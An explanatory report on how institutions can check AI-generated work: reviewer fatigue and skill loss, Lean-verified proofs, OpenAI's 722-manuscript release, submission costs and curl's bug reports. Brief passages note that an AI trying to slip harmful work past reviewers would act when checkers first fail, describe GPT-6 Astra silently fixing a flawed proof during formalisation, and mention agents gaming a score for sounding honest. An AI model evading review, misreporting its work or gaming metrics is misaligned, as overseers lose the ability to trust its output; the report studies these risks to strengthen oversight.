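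Majority voting can increase the share of targets that checkers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that adding judges reduced misses in most conditions, but not where each judge already missed more than half of the targets. If three independent judges each miss 60% of targets, their majority vote will miss 65%, and with nine such judges it will miss 73% (own arithmetic). When targets are rare, a flag from one judge should be enough to trigger a closer look.

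Readers who confer may lose their independence. Two people who searched together were among the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's answer when they must commit to their own before seeing it. Explanations from the AI are a less dependable way to reduce over-reliance. They can increase it, and they help only when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task alone.

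Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's has drawbacks. The reviewer has to do the whole task, which removes most of the time the AI was meant to save, and may then defend a mistaken first answer. The experts in *EduPanel* had their own ratings and changed few of them after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Of the revisions made where the AI was wrong, 17% counted as misdirected, or about 11 of 312 ratings (own arithmetic). This suggests the experts were hard to mislead but almost as hard to correct. Committing first also would not have protected the pathologists whose own errors the AI happened to repeat.

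Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their data was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond dividing the work this way. The policy also means that a larger share of the records people see contain errors. But it is only as safe as the AI's confidence is accurate, so the automated cases still need random checks.

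Shorter sessions are an obvious precaution against fatigue and wandering attention, and Naito treats the limits of sustained vigilance as well established. But the studies of rare targets offer little guidance on how long a session should be. Checkers will also still expect faults to be rare, however short the session. If one record in 1,000 has a fault, someone who reads 50 at a sitting will find a faulty record in front of them about once in 20 sittings.

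### Measuring and keeping unaided skill

A reviewer who always works with an automated checker may slowly lose the ability to work without it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. After doctors began using AI to detect adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort might explain some of the drop.

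Gan and Gan model an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping its staff in practice against the harm from missed errors. Human skill and the automated checker both supply evidence, so a better checker makes extra human skill less useful as long as the checker is working. The organisation then rationally lets skill decline. The table gives their simulated detection rates for three checkers at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

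| Automated checker | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from assumed parameters and do not predict what would happen in a real organisation. The best checker gives the lowest total cost in the model, but its weakness is concentrated in the first periods of a failure, which matters if errors cluster there. Gan and Gan point out that an AI system trying to get harmful work past its reviewers would choose those periods.

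Their measurement method also uses d′. If two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up. An organisation tests its reviewers without the checker, on new cases with known answers, and squares the resulting d′. It then subtracts the squared d′ of people without the specialised training, and the remainder is the skill it has to maintain. In the middle row of the table, the unaided d′ is 1.645 and its square is about 2.71. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a skill of 2.46. To detect 90% of errors without the checker, reviewers would need a d′ of 2.93 and a skill of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

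The same test can reveal when reviewers defer to the automated checker. The checker's own squared d′ is 6.25, so reviewers who use it well should reach a squared d′ of 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96, or a d′ of 2.99. If they reach only 2.6, their detection rate is 83% instead of 91% (own arithmetic). In that case, either their evidence overlaps with the checker's or they are ignoring some of their own evidence, perhaps because they defer to the checker.

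New training takes time, so the organisation needs a reserve of skill. If a share s of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to become useful, the organisation must start with the skill it needs divided by s^(L − 1). With 90% survival and a lag of four periods, that is 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37 times what it needs. It can start with less if training is already under way or if it accepts more false alarms for a while. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection in the bottom row from 21.5% to 50.6% when the checker first fails.

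Some industries already require practice. In the United States, reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and those who fall short need 40 supervised hours before returning. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan would set the minimum amount of practice by the detection rate it secures instead of by hours. More simply, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* suggests taking the AI away from time to time.

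The tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 clean records, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. If reviewers truly detect half of all errors, an organisation could then only estimate their detection rate as between about 31% and 69% (own arithmetic). To detect a 10% loss of skill in one period, it would need larger tests or results pooled across reviewers.

A test in which half of the records are faulty also measures people under unusually favourable conditions. Sensitivity should carry over to routine work, but Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that the criterion won't. If rarity leads the reviewers in the middle row to adopt a stricter criterion, wrongly flagging 1% of sound records instead of 5%, their unaided detection falls from 50% to 25% with no loss of skill (own arithmetic). Planting a few faults in ordinary work without warning would reveal this drop, but a scheduled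 examination would not.

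## Asking for evidence that is quicker to check

Even an alert mathematician needs days to follow a long proof. An institution can shorten the checking by asking for different evidence, such as a proof that a computer can check or a test that makes a faulty program fail. This moves some of the work from the checker to the producer.

For proofs, the usual quicker-to-check evidence is a version in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A mathematician doesn't have to read a proof that Lean has accepted, but does have to read the formal statement to make sure it states the theorem they wanted.

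Suppose the institution with 10,000 AI-written proofs asks for a Lean version of each. The AI system produces one for 40 of the 100 valid proofs. It also produces one for 99 of the 9,900 invalid proofs, by misstating the theorem and proving something easier. If reading a formal statement takes a tenth as long as a full check, mathematicians can read all 139 in the time of about 14 checks and identify the 40 valid proofs. They can use the other 86 checks on the highest-scoring proofs without a Lean version. With an AUC of 0.90, they would find about 16 more valid proofs, for a total of 56 instead of 27 (own arithmetic).

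If the institution rejected every proof without a Lean version, it would lose 60 of the 100 valid proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it because the argument relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. A strict rule would therefore shut out whole fields that few people have formalised. It seems better to give formal proofs a faster route than to require them.

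Formalising a proof used to be slow work for experts, but AI systems have made it much faster. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, in about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. A large AI company can therefore reasonably supply formal proofs with its results. But if formal proofs become easy enough to produce, even the statements alone could be too many for people to read.

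### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result.

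| Part of the release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | About 4,000 |
| Families of results published | 372 |
| Problems that OpenAI claims to have fully solved | About 234 (63% of 372) |
| Problems solved only in special cases | About 100 (27% of 372) |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | About 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |
| Other manuscripts repaired or clarified | 14 |

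The 42% comes from OpenAI's notes on the collection, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, puts the number of formalised main results at 300 in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). That is about 42% of 722, so the percentage probably refers to manuscripts rather than to the 372 families. Quanta Magazine reports a lower share, about a third.

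OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

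None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to the blog thezvi (2026). This is very weak evidence that Lean proofs protect against such errors, because all three were withdrawn over one mistake, and more than half of the collection had no Lean proof anyway.

The error also shows how much these papers depend on one another. Leech and colleagues cite a 62-page manuscript that claims to settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being right, there would be only a 73% chance that all three were right (own arithmetic). Referees should therefore start with the results that many other papers use.

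The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the collection by then. A random sample would give a better estimate, though not a precise one. If referees checked 30 of the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs and found them all correct, about 40 of the 420 could still be wrong (own arithmetic).

### Complaints from the people who had to read them

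Mathematicians complained about the writing as much as about the errors. A senior colleague of Lee's found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at and thought they cited other authors better.

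Mathematicians found it hard even to choose what to read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and one had a formal proof. OpenAI supplied a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

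The First Proof project, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives an idea of how much refereeing a release of this size would need. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 experts graded 39 written proofs in its second round, with two or three referees for each proof. With two or three referees each, 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reports, about 18.5 times as many as those experts wrote (own arithmetic). This may understate the work, because First Proof chose problems with short proofs.

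Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician, who said the day of the release had begun a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The two reactions are compatible, since a collection can contain extraordinary results and still leave other people with an unreasonable amount to check.

### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI had taken advice on the release from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of the members about creating an advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. Members accept no payment, and AGMAI has no power over any company's decisions.

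AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and appeared a week before the release. It started from the long-standing norm that authors should understand the argument in their paper, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. AI systems can now produce arguments that the person who asked for them can't follow, which leaves readers to do checking that the author would have done. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

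OpenAI followed only some of the advice. It used a public repository, where it keeps earlier versions of corrected papers, and disclosed how many problems it had attempted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not give the prompts or the computing times for individual problems, although Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the proofs. Asked to stop testing on closed models, OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and science, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

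Engadget also described the results as "confirmed" by the advisory group. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them, which fits better with the group's stated purpose of giving advice. Readers of Engadget's account could easily have believed that nine eminent mathematicians had checked the results.

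Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model had failed to solve, which would help others judge its results. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the problems posed, but OpenAI published only those it considered significant enough, so 9% is not a measured success rate. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the other attempts failed, how many gave dull results and how many produced wrong proofs that OpenAI caught.

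### What Lean certifies

Lean contains a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or from earlier results by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of the proof's length or its author's reputation.

An AI system under pressure to succeed can still submit something misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a program called Comparator when they tested AI systems on open Erdős problems. Users give Comparator a trusted copy of the statement to be proved. It accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, leaves the underlying definitions unchanged, uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel's check again from the beginning. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the secure environment it runs in, and their own copy of the statement.

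A correct proof can be worthless if the formal statement is wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about prime numbers, but the formal version accidentally covers only even primes greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it even though the proof establishes nothing about the primes the author had in mind.

Such mistakes are fairly common even when experts write the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people formalised and reviewed by hand. AI models later audited the formal statements and found mistakes in 11, which the team confirmed and corrected. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A formal statement sometimes has to include assumptions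 that the author intended but didn't write down.

The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a library of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026. If each correction concerned a different statement, about one statement in seven had been wrong. The true share could be higher if some mistakes haven't been found, or lower if some statements needed several corrections.

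Reading a statement is still far less work than reading a proof. The most famous manuscript in OpenAI's release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues note that this leaves little room for a mistake, and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

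Other statements need more care because they rest on definitions that the AI system wrote for them, which a person also has to read. A formal proof may also cover only part of a paper. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) labels 38 of OpenAI's families, marking 19 as having a formal proof of the headline result and five as having one only for a companion result. These labels come from a first pass through the files and don't show that the proofs ran correctly.

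On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Reading a few hundred statements is manageable for the right specialists, unlike reading 722 papers, but those specialists have to come from dozens of fields.

### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

A correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to turn the proof into Lean, it silently corrected the factors and returned a valid formal proof, so Lean verified the claim even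 though the written proof was still wrong.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous earlier result. In September 2026, the company announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest results in the Lean code need five, so they are weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

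This probably doesn't threaten the main theorem. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Once an expert has confirmed the statement, the Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the lemma from the paper needs to check it like any other lemma.

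Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. So no program can correctly translate every text, including the ambiguous ones. The proof doesn't establish how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers, where people and AI systems can often resolve ambiguities from context.

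### Agreeing on the statement first

Much of this trouble comes from having the same AI system write both the proof and the formal statement. An institution can avoid it by fixing the statement before anyone attempts the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with 68 conjectures related to Erdős's problems. Bloom, who curates the Erdős database, chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult. Fifty already had formal statements in a public library. An AI pipeline wrote statements for the other 18, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem.

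Five AI systems then attempted all 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These 340 attempts needed no human grading, and attempts by future systems won't either. People choose and check each problem's statement once, so their work grows with the number of problems but not with the number of attempts. In First Proof, experts have to grade the solutions again for each new system.

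The same approach suits collaborative work. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Choir, a project in which an organiser publishes formal statements and anyone's AI agents can try to prove them. An automatic check rejects submissions that alter a statement or add an axiom. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, takes finished work instead and adds an AI review of whether the formal statement is a fair version of the informal one. Its policy states that this isn't expert review, but it could help experts decide which statements to read first.

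Fixing the statement in advance works only for questions that somebody has already asked. It doesn't help when an AI system discovers an unexpected theorem, as may have happened with some of OpenAI's results. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

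### Whether the result matters

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether anyone needed the theorem or whether it is new, so it would not have caught Gemini's misreadings of Erdős's problems. Of the 30 manuscripts in Buzzard's search, seven were relevant, and judging that required someone who knew the field.

Judging whether a result is new takes the same kind of knowledge. In August 2026, OpenAI published an earlier set of results in a paper of nearly 250 pages and said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts who read the paper closely, two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. A proof can be correct without proper citations, so a proof checker would not have detected the problem.

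Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a formal proof of millions of lines hardly helps with that. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records that participants in a Harvard summit in October recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries. The same month, Buzzard told a Royal Society meeting in London that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

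### How far the checking has got

By late November, more than half of the proofs in OpenAI's release still had no Lean verification, according to Infobae. Sutherland expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. A post on the thezvi blog soon after the release had been more confident, on the grounds that many mathematicians would love to find mistakes and would have found far more of them by then if the proofs were bad. This argument would be stronger if the papers were easier to read, because experts can't find mistakes in a manuscript they have given up on.

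Formalisation has meanwhile spread to mathematics that people wrote. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom Math, a start-up, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work, but they had been much less impressed in May, when Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks and readers found the result full of errors. A company's claim to have formalised something therefore still needs an outside check.

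People now disagree about who should do the outside checks. On 25 October, AGMAI advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians see results first, because this gives unequal access and lets a company benefit from the reputation of the people it picks. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that OpenAI chose its first reviewers this way the next day for two of three new results. One was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. OpenAI published that proof with a Lean version, and the experts it had invited, including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, stressed that their participation did not certify the result.

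The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, five physicists have a 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Waiting spares others from reading a proof that may be wrong, but until the release only those five people can check it.

### Reproducing a software flaw

A report of a software flaw can include a test that makes the program fail, which a computer can check. The maintainer runs the test in a safe environment instead of searching the code for a flaw that may not exist. If, for example, examining a written report takes two hours and running a test takes five minutes, a maintainer can dismiss 24 false reports in the time that one would otherwise take.

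The test has the same limitation as a Lean proof with a doubtful statement. It shows that the program misbehaves under the conditions of the test, but not that the misbehaviour is a security problem. The conditions might never occur in real use, or the program's documentation might warn against them. Somebody who knows the software has to judge whether the flaw is a security problem, how serious it is, and whether another report has already covered it.

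After a flaw is confirmed, the maintainer still has to write a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it, whereas a confirmed theorem needs little further work. Suppose an automated system reproduces 200 flaws a week, security experts can confirm 100 and maintainers can patch 30. The confirmation queue grows by 100 a week and the patch queue by 70. If the experts double their capacity, the confirmation queue stops growing, but the patch queue grows by 170 a week and no more users are safe than before (own arithmetic).

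A team that uses AI to find flaws can therefore help more by sending a tested patch with each report than by sending more reports. A maintainer still has to review the patch, because a change that stops the test from failing might only hide the flaw. The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database formed at a later stage, after the reports had become public.

### AI critiques as an aid to the checker

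When no complete formal test exists, an AI system can at least point a human checker to a possible mistake, much as OSVERIFY's error proposer does for its validator.

In the audit of the *Annals of Mathematics* statements, for example, two AI models, one of them run twice, searched all 50 for mistakes after people had formalised and reviewed them. The team then only had to check the suspected mistakes instead of rereading every statement, and corrected 11 statements. Nobody has reported another mistake since the statements were released. However, the paper doesn't compare this with a second human review, so it shows that critiques can catch errors people miss, but not how much they add to another careful reading.

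Bastounis and colleagues had similar help with the Navier–Stokes proof. They told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about one lemma, and in under four minutes it described the discrepancy between four and five derivatives, citing the page of the paper and the lines of code. They could confirm the discrepancy directly. But they had already chosen the lemma, so the case is weak evidence about whether the model would have found the discrepancy by searching the whole paper.

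A critique is much less useful if it doesn't identify where the error is. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's release, and the model dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A reader can do little with such a verdict except check the whole proof, which the critique was meant to make unnecessary.

An AI review that reports no errors can also mislead. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. After one AI model repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVERIFY then found another error that broke it. Checkers should therefore read the proof before the critique, as they should with any AI verdict.

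### Research with no formal test

Most research makes no claim that a proof checker could verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results, so working code was not enough to show that the research was good.

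Two cases can't establish how often AI-run research fails, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own approach. But these authors were probably the best-qualified judges, because they had already worked on the same questions. For a new question, no such judges exist, so a reviewer would have to learn the problem as well as read the answer.

Measurable targets make results easier to check. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (August 2026), AI agents that study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, worked towards such targets. When the target is a score, someone can rerun the measurement without following the agents' reasoning.

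The score needs protection against luck, however. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, none of which works, and each measurement has some random error. The best idea will still appear to beat the starting point by about 3.2 standard deviations. Measuring that idea again on fresh data would bring its expected advantage back to zero (own arithmetic). But fresh data can't correct a badly chosen target. If the score rewards an AI system for sounding honest, agents could raise it repeatedly without making the system any more honest. A person therefore has to examine the target as carefully as a mathematician examines a formal statement.

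## Limiting what enters the queue

Faster checking helps only temporarily if submissions keep increasing, so an institution may also try to reduce how many it receives. The effort of producing a submission used to help keep the number down, because people rarely made that effort without some hope of success.

### Effort as a signal

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how effort can carry information even when it produces nothing useful. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, and each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to raise their pay by 1, so they don't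 study. The more productive workers spend 0.75 for the same raise, so they do, and employers find that their rule correctly identifies them.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If education became ten times cheaper for everyone, employers could restore the separation by requiring ten times as much. But if a machine did the studying at the same price for both groups, no requirement would separate them. AI systems come close to this case. Someone who had found a real software flaw used to be able to write a detailed report much more easily than someone who hadn't, but a language model can describe a real or imaginary flaw in a minute.

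Hiring provides the most direct measurement of a signal losing its value. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan summarises a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing site. Applicants who used AI got 51% more callbacks, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and callbacks fell by 51%. Employers gave more weight to past work, which is harder to fake but which newcomers don't have.

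### Who submits when submitting is cheap

In the simplest model, a submission requires money and effort worth d and has probability q of winning its author a prize worth R. The author submits when the expected prize, qR, is greater than d, which means q must be above d ÷ R.

Suppose the prize is worth $10,000 and three groups of people could submit records. The first group has 100 records, each with a 30% chance of being valid, the second has 1,000 with a 3% chance, and the third has 10,000 with a 0.3% chance. Each group has 30 valid records. The table shows which groups submit at each of three submission costs, and what an institution that can check 100 records then finds. The last two columns use screens with normally distributed scores, as in the running example (own arithmetic).

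| Cost of submitting | Lowest q worth submitting | Submissions | Valid submissions | Found by random checks | Found with an AUC of 0.90 | Found with an AUC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5% | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $50 | 0.5% | 1,100 | 60 | 5.5 | 36 | 46 |
| $5 | 0.05% | 11,100 | 90 | 0.8 | 23 | 38 |

Cheap submission triples the number of valid records in the queue, but an institution that checks at random finds almost none of them. With either screen, the institution does best at the middle submission cost, and with the better screen it finds more valid records at $5 than at $500. The groups are invented, so the exact figures don't matter, but an institution with a weak screen has more to gain from keeping people out.

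In the model, authors expect every submission to be checked. If they knew that the first two groups were already competing for 100 random checks, a member of the third group would expect to earn only $2.73 from submitting, less than the $5 cost, and would not submit (own calculation). Long queues therefore deter some weak submissions on their own, until the cost of submitting falls further.

A bigger problem is that authors act on their own estimate of q. Someone whose AI assistant has praised a worthless proof may think it has a 50% chance and pay almost any fee, while a modest expert with a good proof may not submit it. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they accept 1% of worthless records, submitting one is worth $100 on average, so anyone who can produce one for less profits by submitting it. If overworked reviewers let more errors through, people will submit more worthless records.

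### Fees, deposits and quotas

When AI has reduced d to $5, a fee of $495 restores the old cut-off of 5%. But it also excludes a student who has a 30% chance of success and only $200, even though her record is worth as much to the institution as that of a professor with the same chance.

A deposit, which the institution returns if the record proves valid, costs people with good records less than a fee does. A deposit of $521 gives the same 5% cut-off as the $495 fee, but someone with a 90% chance of success loses only $52 on average, and someone with a 30% chance loses $365 (own arithmetic). The student still needs $521 in hand. The deposit also depends on reviewers recognising a valid record. If they reject half of the valid proofs that use an unfamiliar method, an author with such a proof has an even chance of losing the money.

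Either system puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of being right but would be worth 100 ordinary results if it were. On average it is worth two ordinary results, compared with 0.3 for a conventional idea with a 30% chance. But if its author receives the usual $10,000 prize for success, submitting it is worth only $200 to her on average, so she won't pay $500 to submit it.

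A quota is free for submitters and encourages them to send their best work first. Under a quota of two papers a month, someone with ten promising papers, each with a 30% chance of being valid, would have to hold back eight, including 2.4 valid ones on average. Someone with 1,000 machine-written papers, each with a 0.3% chance, would hold back 998, including about three valid ones (own arithmetic). The quota saves far more checking in the second case for a similar loss of valid papers. But if 11,100 people send one paper each, it removes nothing. Quotas work only where a few people send much of the material and can't easily open more accounts.

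### The experience of a journal

The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, have published a study of their own submissions. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues examined 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from five years. They used Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and used the two years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 for comparison.

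Submissions have risen by 42% since that release, while the quality of the writing has fallen. This fits the model, in which more people submit weaker work when d falls. The journal rejected most of the AI-heavy papers, many of them after a deputy editor's first look, and papers with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal. The first look works as a screen, but it takes senior editors' time. The average of 1.5 reviews per submission (own arithmetic) suggests that many papers never got past it.

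Pangram measures wording, which limits what the study can establish. A sound study polished with AI can score high, and a fabricated one typed by hand can score low. Papers from before ChatGPT help to show how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing, but not how much edited AI text it misses. Editors may also dislike prose that sounds like AI, so the link between high scores and rejection may partly reflect their taste. Older papers have also had longer to find a journal, which would exaggerate the advantage of low scores unless the analysis compared papers of the same age. These limitations make the results poor grounds for rejecting papers by their AI score. They don't cast doubt on the 42%, although AI may not have caused all of it.

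Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief and one of the study's authors, puts much of the blame on universities that reward the number of publications. He proposes that they judge scholars on their best few contributions. In the model, this lowers R for every paper after the first few, so it discourages surplus papers without charging anyone. Pierce acknowledges that it would take evaluators more time than counting publications. Some of the checking would therefore move from journals to universities.

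More than 30% of the journal's reviews also show some use of AI, and these are harder to read and focus less on data. Requiring authors to write, for instance, three reviews for each paper they submit seems fairer than charging a fee, but it does less to limit submissions once AI can write the reviews.

### Bug reports at the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. For years it ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people who reported real security flaws. By January 2024 it had paid $70,000 for 64 confirmed problems, according to The New Stack, or about $1,100 each (own arithmetic).

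In May 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, began requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI. That July, in the blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. It's FOSS (2026) reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and that some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability. At the end of that month, the project ended the bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. It soon returned to HackerOne, and *curl security moves again* (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake.

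When curl returned to HackerOne in March, made-up reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports had gone up. The figures in the table come from Stenberg's posts, except for the share confirmed in spring 2026, which comes from a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
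| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | Not given |
| July 2026 | None accepted | None |
| Several days in October 2026 | About ten a day | Not given |
| 5 November 2026, from one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven new reports in one week in April, one of them a real vulnerability, which fits the spring figure. At two reports a week, 5% of them real, the team had found one vulnerability every ten weeks. At one report a day, 15% of them real, it would find about one a week (own arithmetic).

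Stenberg attributes the better reports to changes in tooling, not to the end of the bounty. When asked on Mastodon what the project had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of dozens of other projects saw the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain. Ending the bounty may also have helped by removing the incentive to invent flaws for money, but the two changes came so close together that curl's figures can't separate their effects. The figures do show that removing the cash prize didn't reduce the volume of reports. Reporters could still earn public credit, and better tools had lowered d and raised q.

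### When the reports are mostly right

Accurate reports can take more work than false ones. Stenberg used to spend his time dismissing reports of functions that didn't exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says each report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. By then, several people were also running the same tools and reporting the same flaws.

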